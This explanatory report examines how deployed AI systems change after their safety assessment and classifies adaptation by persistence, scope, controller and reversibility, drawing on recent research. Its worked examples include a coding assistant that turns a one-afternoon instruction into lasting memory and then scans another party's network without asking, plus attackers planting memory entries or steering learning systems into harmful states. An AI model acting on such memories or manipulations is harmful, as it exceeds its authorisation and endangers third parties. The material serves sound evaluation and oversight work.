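# How AI systems change after deployment: classifying adaptation by persistence, scope, controller and reversibility

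## What does a safety assessment assume about the system it assessed?

A safety assessment examines what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, usually before release. Assessors test the system on standard sets of questions (benchmarks), try to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), watch it work through tasks with software tools, and write up what they find. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the system, and customers and regulators continue to rely on them for months afterwards.

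An AI system can change after its safety assessment. A chatbot stores notes about its user, a company rewrites its assistant's instructions, or a developer swaps in a retrained model. Adaptation is any change after deployment in how an AI system responds to the same input, whatever part of the system changed. Much of it is harmless, and some of it is the reason people bought the product. But some adaptations mean that the old test results no longer describe the system in use, and identifying them requires knowing what the assessment assumed.

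### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Large language models, the text-generating models behind today's chatbots, mostly follow the sequence "train, freeze, evaluate, deploy", described in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer then freezes the weights, meaning they are no longer adjusted. Evaluators test the frozen model, and the same model is then deployed. Because its weights stay fixed, the model does not learn from people while they are talking to it.

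The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, through this cycle. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Programmers then use it for months while the developers collect feedback, train a second version, evaluate it and release it. Similarly, when a government institute tests a model, its report is informative about the public's product because the developer releases the same model. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the models match because, as the essay concedes, companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve.

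A safety assessment relies on the fixed-model premise, which holds that the system in use behaves as the assessed artifact did, for every user and at every later time. The assessed artifact is the exact configuration that the evaluators tested, with its weights, instructions, tools, stored data and settings. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) splits the premise into invariance over time and invariance across users. A system can have one without the other. If a developer retrained a model every week and served the result to everyone, all users would face the same system on a given day, but it would differ from the system of the month before. Both kinds of invariance require the probability of each answer to stay the same. Two people may still get different wording from the same system, because language models generate text with some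 randomness.

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, evaluators currently test models in long conversations, as well as versions that someone has trained further and versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testing these versions gives some idea of how a user could change the model by retraining it. But they are still snapshots chosen in advance, and monitoring after release does not fully make up for that. Developers tune their monitors on the snapshot too, so a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble may raise false alarms or miss new kinds of failure once that reasoning has changed.

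*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 26 experts, describes early assessment methods that explicitly required the model to stay unaltered after assessment and the data it meets to keep the same statistical pattern. The study considers this hardly applicable in practice, because drift can start at any time and nobody can predict it. Under other methods, which allow for change, the assessor describes the test environment precisely, and any departure from it is grounds for a new assessment. This is workable for a product with two releases a year, but an assistant that writes notes after every conversation would need endless testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after each step infeasible where adaptation is frequent and differs from user to user.

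### Where the premise sits in an assurance case

Showing that a system is safe takes an argument as well as test results. Safety engineers call the written argument an assurance case, or safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it is usually organized as a tree. For CodeBot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe as an assistant for professional programmers. One supporting claim would be that it does not supply working malware, and the evidence for that claim might be a record of two thousand malicious requests and CodeBot's replies.

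The record describes the artifact that evaluators assessed in a test environment, whereas the claim is about a product in use later. Inferring the claim from the record requires the fixed-model premise, which often isn't written down. If the premise is false, the record is still accurate about what the evaluators tested, but the part of the argument that rests on the record no longer supports the claim.

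An assurance case can address change explicitly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of ready-made argument structures for machines such as self-driving vehicles, includes a branch on "change infrastructure", in which the operator argues that policies exist for altering the system in a controlled way and that the arrangements for handling change can themselves accommodate change. The paper lists better machine-learning performance, new hardware and security patches among the changes to expect, and notes that altering a machine-learning component may require additional work to assess the effect. This design is sensible for changes that go through an engineering department, but much of what alters a language-model product does not.

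### The parts of a deployed system

An AI model is the component that computes outputs from inputs. An AI system, which is what people use, consists of one or more models and the interface and configuration around them. Several parts of the system supply text to the model's context window, which is the text the model can read at once. A session is a continuous interaction within a single context window.

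| Part | What it is | How it changes after release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that turn input into output | The developer trains further and releases a new version; in research systems, weights also update during use |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that changes behaviour without altering the base model | Someone trains an adapter, then attaches it, swaps it or removes it |
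| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | The developer or the deploying organisation edits the text |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as web search or running code | Someone adds a tool or widens its permissions; the outside service behind a tool may also change |
| Document store | A collection that the system searches for passages to put in front of the model (retrieval-augmented generation) | Staff or automatic feeds add, correct and delete documents |
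| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The system writes notes during use; some products let users edit or delete them |
| Conversation history | The text of the current session | It grows with every turn and normally drops out when the session ends |

Only the top two rows involve weights. A company that rewrites the prompt and connects a new tool can end up with an assistant that behaves quite differently from the one it bought, even if the weights stay the same.

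Researchers differ on which changes they count as relevant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay treats whether the weights change as decisive. Pacchiardi and colleagues count changes in context, storage and weights, but only where the system adapts continuously to its own experience, which excludes new releases and one-off retraining by a user. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) surveys 48 techniques and excludes output filters, watermarks and human review, but stresses that regulators may still care about those. For deciding whether test results still apply, it seems right to count all of these changes, because loosening a filter can let a harmful answer reach a user even when the model is unchanged.

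### State, input and output

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the premise a formal version. Let x be the current input, for instance a question, and let z be the system's state: everything inside the system that affects its next output apart from the current input, including weights, memory and conversation history. The system then draws its output y from a probability distribution

p(· | z, x),

where the dot stands for any possible output, and the bar means "given". Both the state and the input shape the answer. After each turn the state may change as well, through an update rule that depends on the input, the output and whatever feedback r comes back from the environment. Written as a function, with z′ for the new state:

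z′ = U(z, x, y, r).

The rule U differs between systems. In some products it only appends the last exchange to the conversation history. In others it also writes a note to memory or adjusts the weights. In its strictest form, the fixed-model premise assumes a frozen system, in which U changes nothing and z keeps its initial value z₀ through every turn and session. The output distribution then depends only on x, so the same question has the same chance of each answer regardless of who asks it or when.

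Suppose evaluators send a fresh copy of CodeBot, in state z₀, the request x: "Write a script that finds open ports on this network." In 90 of 100 runs, CodeBot first asks whether the user has permission to scan the network. Three months later, the memory of one user's CodeBot contains a note that the user tests network security for a living and has standing authorisation. Call this state z₁. Given the same request, CodeBot now writes the script immediately in 95 of 100 runs. (These figures are invented.) The weights and the request have not changed, but p(· | z₁, x) differs from p(· | z₀, x), and the evaluators reported only the latter.

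Whether this is a fault depends on facts outside the formula. If the line in memory is true, CodeBot has become more useful to a professional. If the user invented it, or CodeBot took it from a file somebody else wrote, CodeBot has lost a safeguard. The evaluators' figure of 90 in 100 doesn't show which is the case.

Holding x fixed in the comparison distinguishes adaptation from a change in the inputs, which can look similar from outside. Brecker and colleagues describe a model at the grocery service Instacart that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when shoppers abruptly changed their habits at the start of the pandemic. The inputs had changed and the model had failed to adapt to them. An assessment can become outdated for this reason too, but the remedy is different, because the problem would not have appeared in any log of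 changes to the system.

Conversation history is harder to classify, partly because it can be counted in either x or z. If the whole conversation so far is part of x, a chatbot without memory is frozen, because each new session starts from the same z₀. Pacchiardi and colleagues put the history in z, so the chatbot changes with every turn. The chatbot behaves the same under either description, so an evaluator who treats the history as input still has to test across the histories that users might build up, some of them hundreds of pages long, before claiming to know how the frozen system responds. One could move memory into x in the same way, but the evaluator would then have more inputs to cover.

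A constant state z would guarantee constant behaviour, but the premise can hold even when z changes. For example, a note that a customer prefers metric units changes z without changing any safety-relevant answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose to track a coarser description, the behavioural profile, which consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses). They borrow the idea from psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. The profile excludes particular facts in the state, such as a billing record or a stored access key, as well as the system's tools and permissions, because their effects show only in specific situations. This makes measurement manageable, but a profile can look unchanged even when a newly stored password makes a specific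 harmful action possible.

### Four dimensions and where they come from

A fact about a change is therefore useful to an assessor if it helps determine whether tests of z₀ still apply, for whom, and for how long. The change's persistence, scope, controller and reversibility cover most of these facts.

Persistence is how long a change lasts: one request, one session, across sessions, or until someone replaces it. If a user asks a chatbot without memory to answer in French, it does so until the session ends and then goes back to English. Scope is how widely the change applies: to one session, one user, one organisation or all users. When a bank rewrites its assistant's system prompt, the new instructions apply to all of that bank's customers but not to customers of other banks.

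The controller is whoever or whatever drives the change: the developer, the deploying organisation, the user, the environment or the system itself. When an assistant saves what it reads on web pages, the people who wrote the pages partly drive the change, though they may never have heard of the assistant. Reversibility concerns whether anyone can restore an earlier state, whether the earlier behaviour returns with it, and whether anyone can repair the effects the change has already caused. An administrator can delete a wrong price list from a document store in a minute, but deleting it does not correct the quotations already sent out based on it.

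Software engineers have long classified changes along several dimensions at once. Earlier schemes usually sorted changes by purpose. The ISO/IEC standard for software maintenance, for example, distinguishes corrective, adaptive, perfective and preventive changes, which roughly correspond to fixing a bug, responding to a change in the program's surroundings, improving the program and preventing a future problem. *Towards a taxonomy of software change* (Buckley, Mens and colleagues, 2005) focuses instead on the mechanism of a change and the factors that influence it. A workshop version, *Towards a Taxonomy of Software Evolution* (2003), names four groups of factors: temporal properties, objects of change, system properties and change support. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) describes these as when, where, what and how. According to *An Investigation of the Monitoring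 Activity in Self Adaptive Systems* (Abuseta, 2018), the temporal group covers when a change occurs (before the program is compiled, as it loads, or while it runs) and how often changes occur. "When" therefore does not refer to how long a change persists.

*Modeling Dimensions of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues, 2009) covers programs that modify themselves while running, which, according to the paper, the 2005 taxonomy did not focus on. It lists twenty dimensions under goals, causes, mechanisms and effects, but reversibility is not among them. Two of the dimensions, the source of a change and the degree of outside intervention, are close to what this report calls the controller. The paper also uses the terms "scope" and "duration", but with different meanings from those in this report. Scope is how much of the system an adaptation involves, and duration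 is how long the adapting takes. In one of the paper's cases, traffic cameras along a motorway regroup when one of them fails. The regrouping counts as short-term because it finishes in seconds, even if the cameras then stay in the new arrangement for weeks.

The four dimensions therefore draw on this literature more for its method than for its terms. Afdideh and colleagues come closer to this report's usage on persistence, which they also define as how long a change lasts. But they define scope as the share of the model's structure that a technique modifies, and they treat reversibility as determined by the mechanism.

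That last choice works better for techniques in the abstract than for products. In one document retrieval product, a lawyer uploads a contract and asks a question about it, and the text is gone when the session closes. In another, a firm uses an index of forty thousand documents, updated nightly, to answer questions for all its staff. The technique is the same, but the persistence, scope and controller differ, as does the work of undoing a mistake. Adapters vary in the same way, since a provider can train one for each customer or a single one for everybody. Afdideh and colleagues assign each technique only a typical profile, which whoever documents a real deployment should replace with the profile of the actual implementation. The unit to classify is therefore a mechanism as a particular product implements it. Labels such as "memory" or "fine-tuning" are too general to place on any of the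 four dimensions. Classifying memory, for example, requires knowing whose memory it is, where the product keeps it, and who can write to it.

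## How long does the change last?

A change that lasts for one answer can harm whoever gets that answer, while one that lasts for a year can affect everything the system produces in that time, and test results from before the change may not be accurate for any of it. Two schemes from 2026 sort adaptation partly by how long it lasts, but they start from different questions.

### Levels of continual learning

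Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the part of the system that retains experience. They use "continual learning" for systems that keep learning from what they encounter in use, as distinct from frozen systems.

- A **frozen** system carries nothing forward. A translation service that sends every sentence to the model separately is one example.
- An **in-context** system accumulates the text of the session, and that text shapes later answers until the session ends. A chatbot without memory that keeps answering in French once a user has asked for it is one example.
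- A **storage-based** system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. Chatbot memory works this way, and so do agents that save files or "skills" (stored instructions for a kind of task).
- A **parameter-based** system changes its own parameters in response to experience. These are mainly its weights, but they also include the way its component models connect. A customer-service model that trained itself every night on the day's conversations would be parameter-based.

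Products often combine several levels, since a chatbot with memory also has a context window.

Persistence generally increases from one level to the next, but the level only identifies where the change is located. Weights can change for a few seconds and then revert, and an operator can set a store to empty itself at midnight. The scheme also leaves out deliberate changes by people. If a bank rewrites its assistant's system prompt every Monday, the assistant stays at the same level even though it behaves differently each week, so an assessor also needs a record of those edits.

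### Persistence in the six-dimension taxonomy

Afdideh and colleagues classify 48 techniques, including those that people apply deliberately, on six dimensions: mechanism (what changes), goal, data needed, persistence, how much of the model's structure is modified, and the types of model the technique suits. An adapter, for example, typically updates parameters, specialises a model efficiently, needs tens to hundreds of labelled examples, lasts until a later update, modifies only part of the model or an attachable module, and suits neural networks but not older methods such as decision trees.

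The taxonomy has seven main categories of persistence. The examples here are partly the survey's and partly invented.

| Category | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session-ephemeral | Until the request or session ends; only the text in front of the model changes | A user pastes in two sample answers for the model to imitate |
| Transient | While the model runs; its internal values or weights change and then return | An operator adds a "steering" vector to the model's intermediate calculations |
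| Version-persistent | Until someone replaces the prompt, document store or similar item; the weights stay the same | A hospital loads this quarter's clinical guidelines |
| Scheduled permanent | Until a later update to the weights; the developer planned this one | A developer retrains a model every quarter |
| Ad-hoc permanent | Until a later update to the weights; an unexpected event prompted this one | A developer retrains in a hurry after users find a way around refusals |
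| Bounded cumulative | Weight changes build up over a list of tasks fixed in advance | A model learns to read chest scans, then knee scans, then hand scans, and stops |
| Unbounded cumulative | Weight changes build up with no planned end | A fraud detector updates its weights on each day's transactions |

An eighth category, pipeline-dependent, covers changes to training data. For instance, adding mirrored copies of images to a training set affects the model for as long as the resulting weights are in use.

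These categories mix duration with other properties. Scheduled and emergency updates can stay in service equally long but differ in planning, which matters because a developer can describe a scheduled update to a regulator beforehand. "Cumulative" describes how a change relates to earlier changes. "Session-ephemeral" covers both a single request and a whole session, although a user can do far more to a model in three hundred turns than in one. To decide how long an old test result is in doubt, it's simpler to record duration by itself (one request, one session, across sessions, or until someone replaces the change) and note separately whether changes build up.

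Chatbot memory is clearly storage-based in the levels of Pacchiardi and colleagues, but it doesn't fit neatly into the taxonomy of Afdideh and colleagues. The nearest category there is version-persistent, which they define around items under version control, where each update is a distinct event. A memory that gains a line after every conversation has no such versions. The two cumulative categories don't fit either, because they cover only changes to weights. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that agents with long-term memory may need a further category such as "gradually accumulated".

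### The weights and the system need separate records

Because behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed, Afdideh and colleagues recommend documenting the persistence of the model's parameters separately from that of the system. In their example, a hospital drafts radiology reports with a model it has adapted in three layers: an adapter trained on 5,000 of the hospital's own reports, a searchable collection of clinical guidelines, and a system prompt that enforces a reporting template.

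Only the adapter adds or changes weights. If the hospital logged only the weights, it could record no change in a year when staff replaced the guidelines four times and rewrote the template twice. Each guideline update can alter what the system recommends, and it stays in effect until the next one.

Even a single answer can involve two durations. A guideline passage that the system retrieves for one report drops out of the context window once the draft is finished, but it stays in the document collection, so the system can retrieve it again for the next draft. Whether someone classifies document retrieval as temporary or lasting therefore depends on whether they inspect only the context or the collection.

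Ordinary change logs often don't make clear how long a change will last. Afdideh and colleagues give the example of an entry stating that a medical model "was fine-tuned on recent hospital data", partly to incorporate new guidelines. A reader can't tell whether the guidelines went into the weights or into a document store. Their rewritten entry lists the updates to an adapter and to the document store separately, each with its own persistence. An assessor can then see that the base weights should be unchanged, and can direct new tests at the adapter and the document store. The entry doesn't prove that the engineers carried out the update as described, so the assessor still has to test the whole system.

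### How temporary changes become lasting

Developers have usually built AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, to start afresh with each task. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that this makes safety arguments much simpler. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent should behave well, whatever happened in earlier tasks. This argument no longer works once an agent keeps records that can influence or authorise later actions.

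When a temporary change becomes lasting, the cause is often a routine step. Suppose a user tells CodeBot, "Skip the permission question this afternoon, we're testing our own network." That instruction should last one session, but when the session ends, the product uses a model to summarise the conversation and saves the summary. The summary says "User prefers no permission questions" and omits the limits on time and network. A month later the product retrieves that line, and CodeBot scans somebody else's network without asking. The user never requested a lasting change, and no developer approved one.

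Ding and colleagues describe how summarising can remove a date or identifier that a later action depends on, even though the summary still does well on general tests of recall. They also describe how an old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher. If an attacker plants a false entry, it can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering the current prompt doesn't help, because the harmful text is already in storage.

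Changes that persist through files are easier to overlook because people don't usually think of files as memory. An agent that fixes a build problem may write a script or notes into the project folder. In a later session, the same agent or a different one opens the folder and follows the notes. Deleting the chat history, or even the product's official memory, leaves these files in place. Ding and colleagues mention a related case in which an agent derives a procedure from one successful attempt and later repeats it where it no longer fits.

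How long a session's influence lasts therefore depends on the longest-lived place where anything from the session is saved. A vendor may be right that its context window is temporary, but an assessor also needs to know what the product saves elsewhere before the window closes.

### Checking a reset

Changes to a system's weights can also be temporary. In test-time adaptation, a system adjusts its weights to the inputs it is currently processing, without being given the right answers. For example, a model that reads medical scans might receive images from an unfamiliar scanner and adjust its weights until its predictions on them become more confident. Afdideh and colleagues classify this adaptation as transient when the system then restores its original weights. If the restoration fails, an untested version of the model will process the next patient's scan.

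When weights have changed, Afdideh and colleagues suggest checking "reset fidelity", meaning how closely a reset returns the system to its starting point. Steering needs this check less, because it alters intermediate values that disappear when the calculation ends.

The most direct way to check a reset is to compare every weight with a saved copy, which a computer can do quickly. Any difference means the reset failed. But the system may still behave differently even if all the weights match. The adaptation software may also store running averages of recent inputs, cached results or temporary files, and any of these could affect the next answer.

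A second check therefore measures behaviour. Let z₀ be the state before adaptation and zᵣ the state after the reset. The tester sends the same set of questions to the system in both states, several times each, and estimates how far p(· | zᵣ, x) differs from p(· | z₀, x) for each question x. Some questions should be close to the material used in the adaptation, where traces are most likely. For a language model, the tester could also mention an invented fact during the session, reset the system, and ask about it. Finding no difference limits how large a remaining effect could be on questions of that kind, but it doesn't prove the reset was perfect.

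Testers should also repeat the cycle many times, because small errors can add up with some methods of resetting. Suppose the software subtracts each session's update from the weights but removes only 99% of it. After 100 sessions, the leftovers are as large as one full update if the updates all push the weights in the same direction. If the directions are random, the leftovers partly cancel and typically amount to about a tenth of an update. Overwriting the weights with a saved copy avoids this build-up.

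### Replacement and accumulation

Updates that are meant to last can also either replace earlier versions or build on them. Replacing a version removes its faults. If a company has rewritten its system prompt fifty times, for example, only the current text affects the next answer. When updates accumulate, each one starts from the result of the last, so the fiftieth version can contain traces of all the earlier ones.

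Retraining can either replace earlier changes or add to them. A developer who trains each monthly release from the same original checkpoint replaces the previous set of changes, while one who starts from the previous month's release accumulates them. Frequent retraining on user feedback often accumulates changes. Narrow changes can accumulate too. Afdideh and colleagues cite evidence that one family of methods for editing single facts in a model's weights degrades after about ten edits in a row.

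A release test that looks reasonable can miss changes that add up over several updates. Suppose the assessed version of a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the developer approves an update if the refusal rate falls by no more than 0.2 percentage points from the previous version. If each update lowers the rate by exactly 0.2 points, every update passes while the rate falls further below 98%.

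| Updates so far | Refusal rate | Drop from previous version | Drop from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 97.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 6 | 96.8% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 88.0% | 0.2 points | 10.0 points |

All fifty updates pass, yet the model now complies with 12% of harmful requests, up from 2%. If the developer also required every version to stay within one percentage point of the assessed baseline, the sixth update would fail.

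Measurement error makes the step-by-step test even weaker. With 1,000 independently chosen requests per version, the difference between two refusal rates near 98% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, three times the drop the test is supposed to limit. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 39,000 requests per version. Using the same requests for both versions usually helps, because some of the random variation cancels out. But a ten-point drop from the baseline is obvious even with 1,000 requests.

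Comparison with the baseline is also limited because it covers only what the original test measured. An average refusal rate can hold steady while refusals in one dangerous subject fall sharply. The comparison also requires a current version to test, and if each user's assistant learns separately, there are as many current versions as users. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding system that helps a security researcher and, as a side effect of getting better at legitimate work, becomes skilled in attack techniques. An attacker could try to produce a similar result with a series of chemistry-tutoring requests that each look harmless. The developer's release tests would miss both cases because the developer has released nothing new.

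### What happens when an agent reads its own notes

The refusal example assumes that drift is steady, but an experiment suggests that errors in a self-written memory can behave quite differently. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studied agents that write their answers into a store and later consult it.

Each run used one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91M for a fictional company, and a false version that differed by one digit, so the model could not know the truth from training or guess it. In the main experiment, the store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each step, software drew eight records at random and showed them to the model with a plain question about the fact. It then added the model's answer to the store as a new record, and it never removed any. The prompt never stated the truth or warned of errors. After 150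 steps, the store held 160 records.

Chen and colleagues ran this 220 times, using five fairly small open-weight models on 44 topics each. In 173 runs the store ended up mostly false, averaging 95% false records. In 39 it largely recovered, averaging 16%. Only 8 runs finished in between. The average over all 220 runs was 79% false, but only 18 ended within ten points of that figure.

Two runs of Gemma 3 27B with the same settings but different topics ended very differently. In both, seven of the eight records in the first draw were false. In one run, the model answered with the truth from that first draw and went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and 7% of the stored records were false at the end. In the other, it repeated the falsehood from the start and never wrote the truth, and 99% of the stored records were false at the end.

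A little arithmetic shows what drives the store. Suppose it holds n records, a share f of them false, and the model's next answer is false with probability g. The expected share after the next record is (nf + g)/(n + 1), so the expected change is

(g − f)/(n + 1).

On average, the falsehood's share of the store grows when the model repeats the falsehood at a rate higher than that share, and shrinks when the rate is lower. That rate, the probability g, depends on how many false records the model has just read. This feedback pushes runs out of the middle range. When Chen and colleagues removed it by replacing the model with a random process that wrote the falsehood 30% of the time regardless of what the store contained, 113 of 300 simulated runs finished in the middle range.

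However, the average direction doesn't determine how an individual run ends. The formula predicted that four of the five models would improve from their starting point, but most of those models' runs ended mostly false. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the final outcome matched whether the false share had risen or fallen after the first few records. Chen and colleagues withdrew their first explanation for why the outcome settles so early, and they now have none.

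A store that starts out mostly correct can also become mostly false. In further tests on a single model, this happened in half the runs that began with only one wrong record out of ten.

Corrections to an agent's memory work better when they come early. Chen and colleagues inserted 15 true records into runs of 150 steps, varying only the timing. The memory store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came at the beginning, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 40% when they came at the end, compared with 47% when there were none. Each figure rests on 15 runs, but the schedules ranked the same in a repeat with 220 runs each. Timing made a larger difference with 45 true records. The store ended up mostly false in 7% of runs when they came first and 47% when they came last, the same as with no correction. A yearly clean-up of an agent's memory may therefore achieve much less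 than checking its first few entries.

Some plausible safeguards did badly. A filter that admitted only entries agreeing with the majority was harmless or helpful when most of the store's entries were true at the start. When most were false, it kept out corrections and drove every model's store to about 99% false. Labels showing an entry's source made a difference only when they correlated with the truth.

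Several of these numbers depend on the set-up. Real products usually rank records by relevance instead of drawing them at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to the question, in tests of two models on ten topics, the share of runs ending mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began 10% false, and rose to 100% for stores that began 90% false. The ranking kept returning the same eight records, which pushed each store further towards whichever side it had started on. Using invented facts also exaggerates the danger somewhat. Models shown only false records practically always repeated the falsehood when the facts were invented. With real capital cities, they repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Larger models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, ended all 20 of its runs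 with a mostly false store.

The most important condition is that nothing ever leaves the store, so the truth always survives somewhere in it, though a tester who asks only once can miss it. In stores that were 90% false, the four models tested answered correctly in 13% to 23% of single attempts, but for 63% to 75% of questions they answered correctly at least once in eight attempts with fresh draws. Many products let users or software overwrite and delete entries, which can completely remove either the truth or the error. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with a separate study of memories that replace old entries, where the share of errors settles at a steady level instead of going to either extreme. They think most deployed stores fall between the two designs, and make no claim about how often real agents' memories fail in this way.

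## Whom does the change reach?

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a store full of false records misled one agent. If a whole company's staff had shared that store, the same errors would have reached all of them. The number of people a change reaches affects how much harm it can do and how many different systems an assessor has to examine.

| Scope | Who meets the change | Example | Versions in use at one time |
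|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One person, in one conversation | A user pastes in instructions for the model to follow | One per open session |
| User | One person, in every later session | An assistant saves a note about its user | One per user |
| Organisation or site | Everyone who uses one deployment | A bank rewrites its system prompt; a hospital retrains its copy of a model | One per organisation or site |
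| All users | Everyone who uses the product | A developer releases a retrained model | One, except while a release is under way |

A single answer usually depends on all four levels. When a customer asks a bank's assistant a question, the answer depends on the conversation so far, the customer's stored notes, the bank's prompt, and the weights that all of the developer's clients share. A test with a default prompt and an empty memory covers only the shared weights.

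Some products let a change reach a group of users. The documentation for GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, a feature of a programming assistant, distinguishes a user's personal preferences from facts about a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code. Everyone who has access to the feature for that repository gets the facts, whether they are three colleagues or programmers from several companies. An instruction such as "skip the slow tests" therefore applies to the whole team if it is saved as a repository fact rather than a personal preference. Since May 2026, the prompt that asks permission to save a memory has stated which of the two it will be, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). A change can also reach other agents. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) explains that the code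 review agent can use what the coding agent has learned about a repository, until the memory expires after 28 days.

### One large failure or many small ones

Suppose ten million people use an assistant, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the assistant unsafe. If the developer sends one update to everyone, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gets an unsafe assistant and a 0.1% chance that all ten million people do. If each person's assistant gets its own separate update and the risks are independent, the number of people with an unsafe assistant will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000, which is the expected number in both cases.

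With a global update, the developer can focus all its testing on one system and release it gradually. Failures are also easier to notice, because many people encounter them in the same week. When each user's assistant changes separately, each failure harms fewer people, but nobody can test ten million systems. Affected users may not realise that their assistant is unusual, since they have nothing to compare it with. The developer may miss the problem too, because a fault in one assistant out of a thousand barely changes its averages.

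Personal assistants may not fail independently, although the comparison assumes they do. They normally share one update rule, so a flaw in that rule can affect them all. For example, if every assistant saves instructions it finds on web pages, one popular malicious page could alter the memories of a million assistants. The failure would then be global, but the developer would have no one faulty version to replace.

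### Variation over time and between sites

This problem arose in medicine before chatbots had memories. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, discuss medical systems that keep learning after a hospital installs them. They call change in a system over time diachronic evolution. Synchronic variation is their term for differences at the same time between copies, which may be in different hospitals or in different patients' implants. The fixed-model premise excludes both, since it assumes that a model stays the same over time and is the same for every user. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that earlier discussions overlooked the distinction and underestimated how much differences between copies matter.

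Copies that learn locally become different because hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and record-keeping, and even small differences in data can greatly affect what a copy learns. Eventually, two hospitals' copies can produce different outputs from the same patient data. Suppose a manufacturer supplies 200 hospitals and the system updates every month. Central updates would create 12 versions a year, used one at a time, while local learning would create 2,400, with 200 in use on any given day. Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that regulators would need to monitor every copy, at a cost that could deter manufacturers from making such systems. They also point out that having more copies makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong and damage support for the rest.

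Change over time mainly threatens the quality of care. A system may learn a dangerous association after its approval. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a model that learned to classify asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk because of a correlation that was real in its training data but misleading. A system may also overwrite old knowledge while learning something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Doctors then find it harder to judge how far to trust the output. They already cope with new equipment and treatments, but a system that learns continuously may change faster than they can adjust.

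Variation between sites also raises a problem of fairness. One hospital's copy may keep improving while another's stops, so patients receive different care from nominally the same product. Variation complicates consent too, because a patient who moves to another hospital may face different risks, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what they are. Hatherley and Sparrow mostly confine the worry about consent to systems that help deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, because doctors don't normally have to tell patients which software informed their advice.

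However, a model kept identical at every site may be mediocre at many of them, or work best for the largest group. A copy that learns locally can serve minority patients whom the original training data under-represented. An assessor therefore can't treat every difference between copies as a defect, since some differences are the reason for letting the system learn.

### What a clean sample of users can show

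An assessor who can't test every copy can test a sample. Suppose the assessor draws n users at random, copies the state of each one's assistant, tests every copy, and finds none unsafe. If a share p of all states is in fact unsafe, the chance of n clean results is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the states are unsafe.

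If a sample of 3,000 states contains no unsafe ones, the upper bound on the unsafe share is 0.1%, so up to 10,000 of ten million users could still have unsafe assistants. The true number may be far lower, or zero. Lowering the bound to 100 users would take a sample of 300,000 states, again with none unsafe. A frozen system has only one state, so the assessor samples only requests, since nobody can try them all. With per-user change, the assessor has to sample states as well.

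These figures assume perfect tests and independent states. If the tests detect an unsafe state only half the time, the bound doubles to 20,000 users. If the 3,000 users work at 30 firms, and everyone at a firm shares one memory, the assessor has in effect examined about 30 states, and up to roughly 10% of firms could have an unsafe one. The result also applies only to the day of the sample, because the assistants keep changing.

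The bound applies only to the population the sample represents. If 2% of users have fed their assistants thousands of documents over several years, and the assessor samples only new accounts, the result gives no information about those 200,000 people. A sample of simulated users has the same weakness if they behave more predictably than real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe another way a sample can mislead. A learning system may have several attractors, which are sets of states it moves towards from many starting points. Every run in a test environment could lead to a harmless attractor while some rare sequence of inputs leads to a harmful one. A single example is enough to prove that another attractor exists, but proving that there are no more requires knowing every state the system could reach.

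The bound fails if someone deliberately steers the system into a state. Ordinary use might produce a harmful state once in a billion histories, so no realistic sample would contain it. An attacker who knows the right sequence of messages can produce it on demand and publish the sequence for others. The risk then doesn't depend on how often the state occurs among ordinary users. Red-teamers can search for such sequences, but if they find none, they can't claim a bound of 3/n, because an attacker may search differently.

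### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

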